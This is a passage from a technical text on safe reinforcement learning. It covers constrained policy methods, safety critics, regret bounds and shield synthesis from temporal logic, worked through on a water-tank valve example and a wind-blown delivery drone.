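Chow and colleagues construct the allowance from a safe baseline policy. They take its expected remaining cost in each state and divide the unused budget among the steps. With the careful tank policy as the baseline, 20 of the 25 seconds are used, and spreading the other 5 evenly over a 600-second episode gives 1/120 of a second per step. At each step, the new policy may choose actions that raise the expected cost above the baseline's by up to that amount. The improved policy then becomes the next baseline.

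Chow and colleagues prove that if the current policy is within budget, the next one is too, and that it performs at least as well. The proof assumes exact knowledge of the transition probabilities. In the learning versions, neural networks estimate the allowance, so errors in the estimate make the limit inaccurate. Another network then imitates the action probabilities the algorithm computes, so the policy that runs may not satisfy the inequality. They expect the learning versions to be safe too if these errors are small.

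The method was tested on a simulated vehicle in a 25-by-25 grid with obstacles, under a limit on the average number of obstacles it could hit. Once the algorithm found a safe policy, all later policies were also safe. But the learning runs started from random policies, which didn't meet the theorem's main condition, so the vehicle could exceed the limit until the algorithm found its first safe policy.

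### Learned warnings of failure

An expected cost describes a policy as a whole. Rejecting individual actions requires an estimate for each one, which a *safety critic* can provide. This learned function estimates, for each state and action, the probability of a violation later in the episode. *Recovery RL*, by Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), combines a critic with two policies. A task policy, trained to maximize reward, proposes an action. If the critic's estimate for that action is above a threshold, a recovery policy, trained only to reduce that estimate, acts instead.

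The critic first learns from previously collected data that include violations. For most of the tests, the researchers collected such data by deliberately steering the agent into obstacles. This reduces uncontrolled accidents later but requires causing controlled ones first, which for the tank would mean letting it overflow onto the floor a few times. Performance was much worse without this initial training. On one simulated task, 1,000 recorded steps were enough for good results.

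Thananjeyan and colleagues compared methods by their ratio of successes to violations. Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method in six simulated settings, and about three times as high on a surgical research robot that had to avoid obstacles using camera images. They ran each method only three times on the real robot, and they leave formal guarantees to future work.

In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when violations occurred. Either the critic had detected the danger too late, when the agent was already in a dangerous state, or the recovery policy was too weak to escape. Discounting makes late warnings more likely. With a discount factor of 0.9, the critic assigns a risk of only 12% to a violation that is certain to happen in 20 steps.

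The critic can also be wrong about actions that are rare in its training data. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, train theirs to overestimate the risk of such actions. The agent draws actions from its policy until one passes the critic's test. If none passes after 100 draws, it takes the least risky one it found, which may still be unsafe. Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove a bound on the failure probability after each update. It has the same error term as CPO's bound, minus a term for the overestimate. In five simulated settings, their agent had up to 50% fewer failures than earlier methods.

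### Violations in recent tests

These methods from 2017 to 2020 are still standard comparisons, but CPO performs less well in recent tests than in the original ones. *SteinGate* (2026) plots cost during training for several of them. The Lagrangian methods exceeded the cost limit for long periods, and CPO stayed close to or above it, with frequent violations. The paper's own method, which emphasizes rare high-cost episodes, stayed close to the limit.

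*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) reports the share of episodes that violate the constraint on four tasks in which simulated robots drive or walk to a goal. The new algorithm's violation rate was below 0.5% on two of them. On two tasks the rate fell rapidly early in training, so most of the violations occurred in the early episodes.

Results are worse when no cost is acceptable. *SB-TRPO* (2025) reports that a standard Lagrangian method was safe in only 47% of episodes on one navigation task and 45% on another. CPO was safe in 86% and 82%, but its average reward was negative. The paper's new method earned much more reward and was safe in about two thirds of episodes. On an easier task, in which a one-legged robot had to stay within a speed limit, both CPO and the new method were safe in essentially every episode.

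Tomilin and colleagues compared seven safe learning methods on eight simulated tasks with a budget of 25 and found that none was best on all of them. Their main ranking is based on the final policies, and they report violations during training in an appendix. Each run took 500 million steps, which would last almost 16 years at one decision per second, as on the tank. Most of these algorithms were probably never meant to learn from scratch on a real machine, and their results are more informative about training in simulators than about safety during learning.

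### Guarantees for small models

Stronger guarantees exist for systems with a finite number of states and actions, where the algorithm can keep separate statistics for each state-action pair. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, study an agent that runs $K$ episodes of $H$ steps and doesn't know the transition probabilities, rewards or costs. They assume that some policy $\pi_0$ is *strictly safe*, meaning its expected cost $c_0$ is below $d$. Their guarantees depend on whether the agent knows $\pi_0$.

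If it does, the algorithm uses optimistic estimates of reward and pessimistic estimates of cost. After each episode, it updates its estimates for every state and action, together with an error margin that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$ after $N$ visits. It adds a multiple of this margin to the estimated reward, which favors unfamiliar actions, and a multiple to the estimated cost, which counts against them. It then considers only policies whose pessimistic cost is at most $d$ and runs the one with the highest optimistic reward.

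At first, the margins are so wide that even the pessimistic cost of $\pi_0$ can be too high. The agent then runs $\pi_0$ anyway, because $\pi_0$ is already known to be safe. The resulting data about the states that $\pi_0$ visits narrow the margins until the pessimistic cost of $\pi_0$ falls below the midpoint between $c_0$ and $d$. Policies close to $\pi_0$ then also pass the test, such as one that usually follows $\pi_0$ and occasionally tries something else. Running these policies provides data about new states and actions, and the set of permitted policies grows.

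With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true values lie within all the error margins throughout training. The pessimistic cost of every policy is then at least its true cost, so every policy that passes the test is within budget. This is the paper's "zero violation". The regret is at most of order

$$\frac{H^3}{d - c_0}\sqrt{|S|^3 |A| K},$$

leaving out logarithmic factors and terms that don't grow with $K$. This is sublinear, but a baseline that uses up nearly all of the budget makes learning slow, because it leaves little room for experiments.

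The guarantee covers each policy's expected cost, so single episodes may still go over budget. The theorem also allows a very large number of episodes to be spent on $\pi_0$. With 600 states, two actions, 600 steps per episode and a margin of 5 seconds, the bound on that number is about $10^{19}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. The true number is likely to be far smaller, but the regret bound gives an operator little assurance of that.

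If the agent doesn't know a strictly safe policy, but knows that one exists and what it costs, Liu and colleagues offer a weaker guarantee. They return to the Lagrangian method and tighten the constraint to

$$J_c(\pi) + \epsilon_k \le d,$$

where the extra margin $\epsilon_k$ shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{k}$ in episode $k$. This time the cost estimates are optimistic, so the agent is free to try actions that may turn out to be too expensive. In early episodes the margin can be so large that no policy satisfies the tightened constraint. The price then keeps rising and pushes the agent towards caution. The slack that later policies leave makes up for the errors in the cost estimates, and the total violation stays below a constant however long training lasts. The regret grows at the same rate as before.

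The constant bounds the total excess *minus* the total slack. The agent in the price example would satisfy this bound because its running total never exceeds 140 seconds, even though it goes three times over budget once in every 11 rounds forever. The later constant bound by Stradi and colleagues rules out this behavior because it counts only the excess.

### Counting every unsafe step

Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, drop the expectation altogether. Each state has a cost $c(s)$, and a state is unsafe if this exceeds a threshold $\tau$. They add up the excess at every step the agent actually takes:

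$$C(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \big[c(s_h^k) - \tau\big]_+.$$

Neither a cheap step nor a cheap episode can offset an expensive one.

The agent also has to learn which states are dangerous. It starts by assuming that every action is safe, and records each transition it observes. It works backwards from the states it believes are unsafe, marking a state as dangerous if it has seen every action there lead to an unsafe or dangerous state. In other states, it rules out the actions that have led to unsafe or dangerous states and chooses the most promising of the rest.

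After $T$ steps in total, the violation is at most of order

$$\sqrt{|S|T} + |S|^2|A|H^2.$$

The second term arises because there are at most $|S|^2|A|H$ transitions to discover, counting each time step separately, and a bad discovery can affect at most the $H$ steps of one episode. The first term comes from noisy cost readings, which make it hard to tell a state just above the threshold from one just below. Xiong and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on $\sqrt{|S|T}$ in general. But if every unsafe state exceeds the threshold by a clear margin, the first term stops growing and the total stays below a constant. The tank is such a case, since water on the floor is easy to recognize. The constant still isn't zero, because the agent starts without prior knowledge.

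### When an average is the right measure

The best argument for limiting expected cost is that the approach can be applied almost anywhere, because the agent needs only a cost signal. It works even with camera images and large neural networks, for which nobody has a usable model of the dynamics. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes SafeVLA, which applies constrained learning to robot models that take in images and spoken or written instructions. SafeVLA lowered the total safety cost while maintaining task success, and some of its skills transferred to a real robot.

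An average is also the natural measure for costs that add up, such as wear or energy use. A valve wears out after a certain number of movements, and it makes little difference whether they come in a few busy episodes or many quiet ones, so a busy day is acceptable if quieter days follow.

A flood or an injury is different, because quieter days don't repair the damage. Setting the budget to zero would require violations to have probability zero, since costs can't be negative, but the methods depend on having some slack. With $d = 0$, the Lagrange multiplier can never fall, because the cost is never below the budget. The Lyapunov method leaves no room for cost beyond the baseline's own, and the bounds of Liu and colleagues no longer apply, since no policy can have a cost below zero.

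It is hard to verify that a policy meets a very small budget. Suppose the cost is 1 for any episode with an overflow and the budget is 0.001. To be 95% confident that a policy meets this limit, the operator must run that same policy for about 3,000 episodes without an overflow. A learning agent usually changes its policy long before that, so for most of its training it has almost no evidence about the risk it is meant to control.

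The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against mistaking a Lagrangian method for a hard safety filter and says that physical systems often need other safeguards during training and use. For the tank, it would be sensible to set a budget for valve wear and prevent overflow with a separate component that checks each action before the valve moves.

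## Shields computed from a given model

A *shield* is a component that blocks or replaces every action that could lead to a safety violation while the agent learns. Engineers compute it before training starts, from a model of the machine and an exact statement of what must never happen. The agent therefore doesn't need accidents to find out which actions are unsafe.

### From supervisors to shields

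The idea is older than its use in reinforcement learning. In the 1980s, Peter Ramadge and Walter Wonham developed *supervisory control theory* for systems that move from one discrete event to the next, such as a production line. Software can prevent some events, such as a motor starting, but not *uncontrollable* ones, such as a sensor failing. A *supervisor* follows the events and disables those that would lead to forbidden behaviour. As *Model Properties for Efficient Synthesis of Nonblocking Modular Supervisors* (2020) explains, a supervisor may never disable an uncontrollable event. Engineers look for a *maximally permissive* supervisor, which disables no more events than necessary.

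Computer scientists worked on nearly the same problem under the name *reactive synthesis*, which means constructing a program automatically from a logical specification of how it should react to its inputs. The two communities worked largely apart. *Supervisory control and reactive synthesis* (Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues, 2017) sets out the formal connection between the two fields. They are close enough that the synthesis tool in *DCSYNTH* (2019) produces a maximally permissive supervisor. It does this by computing the states from which a controller can always meet its requirement and keeping only the transitions between those states.

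*Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) introduced shields for hardware designs too complex to verify in full. The paper's example is a traffic light controller for a crossing between a highway and a farm road. The two roads must never have green at once, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must have red for a moment before green passes from one to the other. The controller may contain timers, car sensors and rush-hour schedules that nobody can check completely. The shield checks only the three rules and passes on every output that obeys them. The paper's tool produced this shield in a fraction of a second.

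Some earlier methods enforced rules by halting a program or delaying its output until the output was shown to be harmless. A traffic light can't stop or wait, so Bloem and colleagues required the shield to correct a bad output in the same time step. The tank also needs immediate correction, because the water keeps moving while the software waits.

The shield can detect a broken rule at the traffic light from the lights and the emergency signal, but in the tank, a violation also depends on how the water responds after the valve moves. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore added a model of the environment to the construction and attached the resulting shield to a learning agent.

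### The requirement as an automaton

The construction starts from a requirement in *linear temporal logic*, a notation for statements about sequences of time steps. A plain statement such as "open" refers to the current step, and four operators refer to other steps:

- $X\,p$: $p$ holds at the next step.
- $G\,p$: $p$ holds now and at every later step.
- $F\,p$: $p$ holds now or at some later step.
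- $p\;U\;q$: $p$ holds until $q$ does, and $q$ does at some point.

The tank's requirement needs only the first two:

$$
\begin{aligned}
& G(\text{level} > 0)\;\wedge\; G(\text{level} < 100)\\
\wedge\;& G\big((\text{open} \wedge X\,\text{close}) \to (XX\,\text{close} \wedge XXX\,\text{close})\big)\\
\wedge\;& G\big((\text{close} \wedge X\,\text{open}) \to (XX\,\text{open} \wedge XXX\,\text{open})\big)
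\end{aligned}
$$

The second line requires that if the valve is open in one second and closed in the next, it stays closed for the two seconds after that, three in all. The third line is the same rule for opening.

A standard algorithm translates such a formula into an *automaton*, a machine with finitely many states that reads the history one step at a time and enters an error state as soon as the requirement is broken. Its states store the information about past steps needed to check the requirement. Checking the limits on the level takes no memory, but checking the valve rule takes the position of the valve and the number of seconds it must still wait (2, 1 or 0), so six states are enough.

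The automaton can detect an overflow but can't predict one, because the formula doesn't specify how fast water flows. The abstraction supplies that information, and for the tank it can be very crude. It tracks the level in whole litres, rounded down. Each second, the level rises by 0, 1 or 2 litres if the valve is open, and stays the same or falls by 1 litre if the valve is closed. The abstraction leaves out the heater, the energy curve and all probabilities. It must include everything the real tank can do, but it may also include behaviour the real tank never shows, such as a household that switches between full use and none every second.

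### Solving the game by hand

The algorithm combines the automaton and the abstraction into a two-player game. Each state of the game is a water level and one of the six conditions of the valve. Every second, the agent sets the valve and the environment picks any change in level that the abstraction allows. The agent loses if the level reaches 0 or 100. If the agent can win against the worst changes the environment can pick, it is safe however people use the water.

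To find the winning region, the algorithm works backwards. It starts with the set $D_0$ of unsafe states and repeatedly adds the states from which the agent can't be sure of staying out:

$$D_{i+1} = D_i \cup \{\, s : \text{for every action } a,\ \text{some outcome of } a \text{ in } s \text{ lies in } D_i \,\}.$$

When a round adds no states, the set has reached a *fixpoint*. The states added in earlier rounds are dangerous, and the states outside the set form the winning region.

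The computation for the tank takes only three rounds. The first finds six dangerous states. If the valve is open and has to stay open for one or two more seconds, the agent has no choice and the level may rise by 2 litres, so 98 and 99 litres are dangerous in both cases. If the valve is closed and has to stay closed for one or two more seconds, 1 litre is dangerous because the last litre may flow out.

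The second round adds three more dangerous states. An open valve with two seconds to wait is dangerous at 96 and 97 litres, because after one second the level may be 98 or 99 with a second still to go. A closed valve with two seconds to wait is dangerous at 2 litres for the same reason. The third round adds none, because a valve that is free to move always has at least one safe setting.

The agent must avoid these nine states, which gives the following rules for a valve that is free to move:

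| Valve now | Level in litres | Allowed next |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | 1 | open |
| Closed | 2–93 | open or closed |
| Closed | 94–99 | closed |
| Open | 1–3 | open |
| Open | 4–97 | open or closed |
| Open | 98–99 | closed |

If the agent opens the valve at 94 litres, the level may be 96 a second later with two seconds to wait, which is dangerous. If it opens the valve at 93 litres, the worst case is 95, 97 and then 99, and it can close the valve just in time. Closing the valve at 3 litres may lead to 2 litres with two seconds to wait, which is also dangerous. From 4 litres, the level falls to 1 at worst, and the agent can then open the valve. The highest safe level for opening the valve is therefore 93 litres and the lowest for closing it is 4, which matches the earlier arithmetic. The table also contains two limits that the arithmetic didn't cover: an open valve must close at 98 litres,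 and a closed one must open at 1.

The game that Alshiekh and colleagues built for the tank has 602 states. Six valve conditions times a hundred levels would account for 600, and the other two are an error state and a state for behaviour that the abstraction rules out. The researchers note that all but a few states are winning, which fits the count of nine.

### Correctness and minimal interference

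Alshiekh and colleagues prove two properties of the shield. The first is *correctness*. Every state in the winning region has at least one action whose possible outcomes all lie in the region, and the shield allows exactly those actions. An agent that starts in the region therefore always has an allowed action, and any allowed action keeps it there. If the abstraction includes everything the real tank can do, the real tank never overflows or runs dry. The shield then meets the strictest of the four requirements, zero violation, from the first training step.

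The proof holds for any learner, including one that acts at random, contains bugs or is halfway through training, but it relies on strong assumptions about the model. If the inflow reached 3 litres a second, the game would move to the state for behaviour that the abstraction rules out. That state counts as a win for the agent, so the shield would block nothing from then on. An engineer would be wise to set up an alarm that goes off when the game enters that state.

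The second property is *minimal interference*, which means that the shield blocks no more than it has to. If the shield blocks an action, the environment must be able to force a violation after that action, in a finite number of moves that the abstraction allows. Suppose another machine fits the abstraction and the history so far, but picks at random among all the moves the abstraction allows. On this machine, the forcing moves have a positive probability, so the action may lead to a violation whatever the agent does afterwards. A shield that allowed the action would be unsafe on this machine, and the agent could be running on it, given the abstraction and the history.

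Opening the tank's valve at 94 litres can lead to an overflow. If rises of 0, 1 and 2 litres are equally likely each second, the chance of three 2-litre rises in a row, which would overflow the tank, is 1/27, or nearly 4%. The shield has to block the action even though the real household may never leave its taps closed while the inflow is at its strongest. The same argument applied to the two tanks with the boost button, but here the abstraction limits which tanks are possible.

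"Minimal" is therefore also relative to the abstraction, and a coarse abstraction makes the shield block safe actions. Suppose the real level is 3.5 litres and the valve is open. Three seconds without inflow would leave at least half a litre, so closing the valve is safe. But the abstraction rounds 3.5 down to 3, so the shield forbids closing it. A model in tenths of a litre would allow it but would need ten times as many states.

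Even when the abstraction is exact, worst-case analysis gives a one-in-a-billion event the same weight as a common one. In some systems, no action is safe against everything that could happen, so no worst-case shield exists. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests relaxing the requirement in such cases, for example by allowing a small risk.

### Before or after the agent chooses

A *pre-shield* gives the agent a list of allowed actions before it chooses one. At 95 litres with the valve closed, the list contains only one action. The learning algorithm must accept such a list, and several common algorithms have "masked" versions that do.

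A *post-shield* checks each action after the agent chooses it, passing on safe actions unchanged and replacing unsafe ones. It works with any learning algorithm, and even with a finished policy that can't be retrained. The agent may also rank several actions by preference. The shield then executes the highest-ranked safe action and chooses its own only if all of them are unsafe.

Replacement raises the question of what the agent should learn from an action that it proposed but that never took place. Suppose it asks to open the valve at 95 litres, the shield keeps the valve closed, and a reward $r$ comes back. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish four ways of recording this:

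- Credit $r$ to opening the valve, as if the agent had got its way.
- Credit $r$ minus a penalty to opening the valve.
- Credit $r$ to keeping the valve closed, which is what happened.
- Record both the penalised opening and the unpenalised closing.

The first suits algorithms that learn only from actions chosen by their current policy, while the third suits algorithms that can learn from actions chosen by any policy. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends the third, because replacing an action otherwise makes the link between actions and rewards unclear. Penalties improved training when Krasowski and colleagues tested five learning algorithms on balancing a pendulum and steadying a simulated quadrotor. But in one of the grid worlds of Alshiekh and colleagues, agents with penalties settled on a worse path than the best agent without them. The right choice probably depends on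 the algorithm and the task.

None of the four makes it safe to remove the shield after training. An agent that gets credit for the replaced action can learn to open the valve at 95 litres, because each time it tried, the shield kept the valve closed and the outcome was good. A penalty discourages the action, but Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the final policy is not guaranteed to avoid it. Under a pre-shield, the agent never tries the blocked actions, so it has no experience that would teach it to avoid them.

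### What the agent converges to

Many learning algorithms have been proven to eventually find the best policy of an MDP. The proof still holds when a shield is added, because the environment and the shield together form another MDP, whose states are pairs of an environment state and a shield state. With a pre-shield, this MDP has fewer actions. With a post-shield, a blocked action has the same effect as its replacement.

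The argument holds only if the shield does not change during training. If the shield picks replacement actions at random, their probabilities must stay fixed. The learner must also observe the shield's state or be able to infer it. In the tank, this state consists of the level, the valve position and the waiting time, which are all already part of the MDP. If the learner saw only the level, a hidden timer would determine whether a request to open the valve at 50 litres succeeded, and the proof would no longer apply.

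The agent converges to the best policy that the shield allows, which may earn less reward than the best policy overall. Suppose the heater is most efficient at 97 litres. The agent can fill the tank to that level, but once somebody has drawn water and the valve has closed, it can't refill until the level falls to 93 litres. The requirement that the tank can never overflow causes this loss, since any policy that meets it has the same limit. With a coarser abstraction, the shield itself would cause part of the loss.

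### Keeping the model small

Solving the game takes time proportional to its number of states and transitions. A laptop can solve the tank's game instantly, but each added component multiplies the number of states. Two such tanks on a shared supply pipe have about 360,000 joint states, three have over 200 million, and four have about 130 billion. Translating a long formula into an automaton can also make the number of states grow exponentially. Krasowski and colleagues conclude that the method of Alshiekh and colleagues suits only small discrete state spaces. But *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* states that current methods handle billions of states, though it adds that real applications may need far more.

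The most effective remedy is to leave out everything that doesn't affect safety, which can keep the shield small even when the task is far too large for planning. A delivery drone's shield doesn't need the temperature or the destination. In the self-driving experiment of Alshiekh and colleagues, the agent receives the car's position and heading, while the shield receives only which sides of the car are within 60 pixels of a wall. In Seaquest, the agent learns from screen images, while the shield uses the submarine's depth, its oxygen and the number of divers on board.

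The shield still depends on measurements of those few quantities. In Seaquest, they came directly from the game's simulator. A real vehicle would have to extract them from camera images, and a shield can't guarantee that the vision system recognises an obstacle.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) deals with sensors that reveal only part of the state. The shield tracks every state the system might be in, given the observations and actions so far. It allows an action only if the agent can still stay safe from the resulting set of possible states. If the tank's gauge is slightly inaccurate, this only tightens the limits. If the gauge were broken and the level could be anywhere between 1 and 95 litres with the valve closed, the shield would allow no action, because the valve must open at 1 litre and stay closed at 95.

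The method of Carr and colleagues requires a model of which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. When the requirement is only to avoid bad states, the model may also contain transitions that never happen in reality. The method takes a lot of computation because it works with sets of states, and there are many more of these than there are states. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) makes the computation easier by splitting the model into connected parts and computing their shields in parallel.

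### Tools

For years, most reinforcement learning projects did not use shields because convenient software was lacking. The main program for computing them, Tempest, ran from the command line and produced a table that users had to connect to their training code themselves. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, which computes and applies shields from Python, the language of most such code. The user supplies a model and a safety property, and TempestPy computes the risk of each action in each state once, before training. A wrapper around the training environment then applies the shield at every step, either before or after the agent chooses an action. To get a worst-case guarantee, the user models other actors as opponents and sets the permitted risk to zero.

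The user also has to write a function that translates the agent's observations into states of the model. For the tank, this function would round the gauge reading down and combine it with the valve's timer. If no action in a state is safe enough, the pre-shield allows the least risky ones.

Pranger and Könighofer also provide MiniGridSafe, a set of small grid environments that generate their own models, so each model matches its environment by construction. Nobody can generate the model of a real machine this way, and they call building faithful models a remaining "formidable challenge". Their program also lists every state individually, which restricts it to small models. They plan to add symbolic methods, which represent large sets of states compactly. *DCSYNTH* already does this with a type of decision diagram, so its running time depends on the size of the diagram rather than the number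 of combinations of inputs and outputs.

### Experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on five simulated tasks. Q-learning and SARSA, which appear in the table, are classic algorithms that estimate the value of each action in each state. A deep Q-network does this with a neural network.

| Task | Requirement | Learner | Time to compute shield | Shielded agent compared with unshielded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
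| Robot in a 9×9 grid | Hit no walls; spend at most two steps in a row on a bomb | Q-learning | 2 s | Learned faster |
| Robot in a 15×9 grid | Hit neither walls nor a moving robot | Q-learning | 0.6 s | One version was the only agent to find the best path |
| Car driving around a block | Hit no walls | Deep Q-network | 2 s | Learned faster; the unshielded car still crashed at the end |
| Seaquest | Surface before the oxygen runs out; don't surface early without divers | Deep Q-network | not given | Same score |
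| Water tank | The formula above | Q-learning and SARSA | under 1 s | Reached the best policy much sooner |

No shielded agent violated its requirement. This follows from the theorem if the abstraction is correct, which the researchers can ensure in a simulation. For the grid worlds, they used an exact model. The absence of violations therefore mainly confirms that the software works, and is weak evidence about real machines. The speed of learning is more informative because it doesn't follow from any theorem.

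In the drone demonstration in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the agent earned a reward for reaching its target and lost some for each collision and a little for every step. The pre-shield was computed on the assumption that a second drone was trying to hit the agent. Training lasted 100,000 steps, and the results are averages over five runs. The unshielded agent collided often, and the author manuscript plots its running total of collisions on a scale up to 1,500. The shielded agent never collided and reached its final reward in a fraction of the time.

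Pranger and Könighofer ran a similar test in 2026. Their agent had to reach a goal in a grid without being caught by a patrolling adversary. Its reward was 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for being caught and −0.01 per step. The shielded agent quickly learned the task. Over the same training period, the unshielded agent never learned to evade the adversary and kept being caught. The adversary followed a fixed route, but the model used to compute the shield allowed it to move anywhere, so the guarantee would also have held against a much smarter adversary.

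### Faster or slower learning

In these two tests, avoiding the opponent was the hard part of the task. The shield handled that part, so the agent only had to learn the way to the target. In Seaquest, by contrast, scoring points is much harder than watching the oxygen gauge, and the shield made no difference to the score.

Shields help most when rewards are rare. Carr and colleagues describe an agent that starts at the entrance to three regions. The first is a dead end, the second always leads to the goal, and the third carries a small chance of disaster. An agent that chooses at random enters the second region in only a third of its episodes, and it may need many visits to the third before it encounters the disaster and can learn to avoid it. A shield that blocks the first and third regions sends the agent to the second in every episode. Post-shields can help further because the agent learns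 about more than one action at a time. In the grid worlds, each correction let the agent update at least two estimates, and up to four if it had submitted three choices.

A comparison between shielded and unshielded agents isn't quite fair, since only the shielded agents benefit from a model of the system. Some of the gain might come from the model's information rather than from blocking actions. Carr and colleagues partly tested this by giving agents a list of the states they might be in, derived from the same model, without blocking any actions. The list helped, but less than the shield did, and the agents still took unsafe actions. The list summarises the past but doesn't show where an action may lead.

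Shields can also slow learning down. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that visits to unsafe states may help an agent understand its task, and that an overcautious shield can keep it from reaching the best policy. If the shield always substitutes the same emergency action, the agent also gets a lot of experience with that action and little with the alternatives. Krasowski and colleagues point out that picking the substitute at random from the safe actions spreads the experience evenly, but makes the agent spend more time exploring and less time using what it has learned.

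When a shield is too cautious, Carr and colleagues propose using it only during training and removing it gradually. In their simulations, agents trained with a shield stayed safe after it was removed, whereas agents trained without one sometimes still acted unsafely. The proof of correctness no longer applies once the shield is removed, so they recommend this approach for cases where entering a forbidden state is unfortunate but not critical. A tank overflowing where the water would do little damage might be such a case.

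## Shields that allow a bounded probability of failure

If the tank's valve sometimes sticks for a second and ignores a command, the environment in the worst-case game can jam it every second. A valve jammed open floods the tank and a valve jammed closed can let it run dry, so every state is dangerous and no shield exists. If the model leaves out the fault, a shield exists again, but its proof doesn't cover a valve that sticks. For sensors and actuators that rarely fail, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends putting the probability of failure into the model and requiring only that the probability of harm stays low.

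This makes a large difference for the tank. At 90 litres with the valve open, a flood takes at least five seconds. If the valve ignores each command with probability 1/1,000, independently each time, the chance that it ignores five commands to close in a row is $10^{-15}$. (Real valves that jam tend to stay jammed, so a serious model would need a separate state for a jammed valve.)

### Risk within a fixed number of steps

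Let $x_h(s)$ be the minimal probability of reaching an unsafe state within $h$ steps from state $s$, which is the probability if the agent always picks the safest action. It is 1 if $s$ is itself unsafe. For every other state, $x_0(s) = 0$ and

$$x_h(s) = \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, x_{h-1}(s').$$

The sum is the risk of taking action $a$ now and acting as safely as possible afterwards. The shield allows $a$ if this risk is at most a threshold $\varepsilon$. Computing all the risks takes time proportional to the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon $h$.

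Suppose the tank has a reliable valve and, as before, the level rises by 0, 1 or 2 litres with equal probability each second while the valve is open. At 98 litres with one more second to wait, the tank overflows with probability 1/3. The risk of overflow is 1/27, or 3.7%, if the valve is opened at 94 litres, and 4/27, or 14.8%, if it is opened at 95 litres. The worst-case shield forbids opening the valve at either level, while a shield with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ allows it at 94 litres but not at 95.

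The horizon must be long enough to include the consequences of an action. With $h = 2$, opening the valve at 95 litres would seem to carry no risk, because the tank can't overflow until the third second. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) recommends a horizon longer than the time between decisions. The horizon must also be finite if every step carries some unavoidable risk, because no action could meet the threshold over an infinite horizon. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests using the mission length, the expected battery life or the time a safety procedure needs.

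### When no action qualifies

By chance, the system can reach a state where every action's risk exceeds the threshold. An agent that opens the valve at 94 litres may find itself at 98 litres two seconds later, unable to reduce the risk below 33%. The designer therefore has to specify a fallback, which may be a fixed action such as braking or landing, or whichever action carries the least risk. The fallback keeps the system running, but its risk can be far above $\varepsilon$.

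Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, avoid the problem with a relative threshold. Their shield allows an action if its risk, multiplied by a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1, is no greater than the risk of the safest action. With $\delta = 0.5$, the agent may take up to twice the smallest available risk. The safest action always meets this condition, so the agent always has at least one allowed action.

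The relative rule can be too loose or too strict. If the safest action has a risk of 20%, the shield also allows one with 40%. If the safest action has no risk, the shield blocks every action that has any. Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, found that in all their test tasks, each of which had a risk-free policy, this shield blocked exactly what a worst-case shield would have blocked.

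### A drone in the wind

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* demonstrates the absolute threshold on a simulated drone that must deliver a package without hitting a building. Each cell of the grid has its own wind direction, and the wind has a 5% probability of pushing the drone off course. The researchers trained one agent without a shield and three with shields that looked 20 steps ahead, with $\varepsilon$ set to 0.00, 0.03 and 0.05.

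| Shield | Path learned |
|---|---|
| None | Shortest route, through the narrowest gap |
| $\varepsilon = 0.05$ or $0.03$ | Between the buildings, slightly further from the walls |
| $\varepsilon = 0.00$ | Longest route, around the outside |

Lower thresholds led to fewer crashes during training. But the two agents allowed some risk learned faster and ended with higher rewards than both the unshielded agent and the one allowed no risk. This is probably because a small allowance ruled out the routes where crashes were common but kept the useful shortcut open. The best threshold depends on the map, and a wider gap between the buildings might have made the zero-risk shield just as good.

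### Risks already survived

The threshold limits the risk of each decision, so the risk of a whole episode can be much higher. Suppose a drone's route has three crossings, each with a 5% chance of a crash, and a safe detour is always available. The operator wants at most a 10% chance of a crash over the whole flight.

At the first crossing, the shield calculates a risk of 5%, because the drone can take the detours afterwards. This is below the 10% limit, so the shield allows the crossing. If the drone survives, the calculation is the same at the second and third crossings. A drone that tries to make all three crossings has a $1 - 0.95^3$, or 14.3%, probability of crashing.

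Whether a risk already survived should count against later ones is a design choice, and *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* sets out three answers:

- *Ignore it.* The shield allows a risky action whenever the agent could still meet the limit from the current state onwards.
- *Count it.* The shield allows the action only if the agent hasn't already used up its permitted risk.
- *Never allow the risk.* The shield blocks the action whatever happened before.

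The article's method ignores past risks because counting them tends to be conservative and hard to compute, and punishes an agent for dangers it has already escaped. The article acknowledges that an agent may then take a risky action at every step and exceed the limit. Never allowing the risk would work for the drone, but could leave other systems with no permitted action.

The objection about escaped dangers seems weak when the operator's limit covers the whole flight. A policy of taking all three crossings crashes in 14.3% of flights, which exceeds the operator's limit of 10%, even though a drone that has survived two crossings is in no more danger at the third than a drone that has made no earlier crossings.

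### The violation budget

It helps to imagine 10,000 flights, of which up to 1,000 may crash.

| Crossing | Drones still flying | Crashes still permitted | Permitted share | Crashes if all cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.10 | 500 |
| Second | 9,500 | 500 | 0.0526 | 475 |
| Third | 9,025 | 25 | 0.0028 | 451 |

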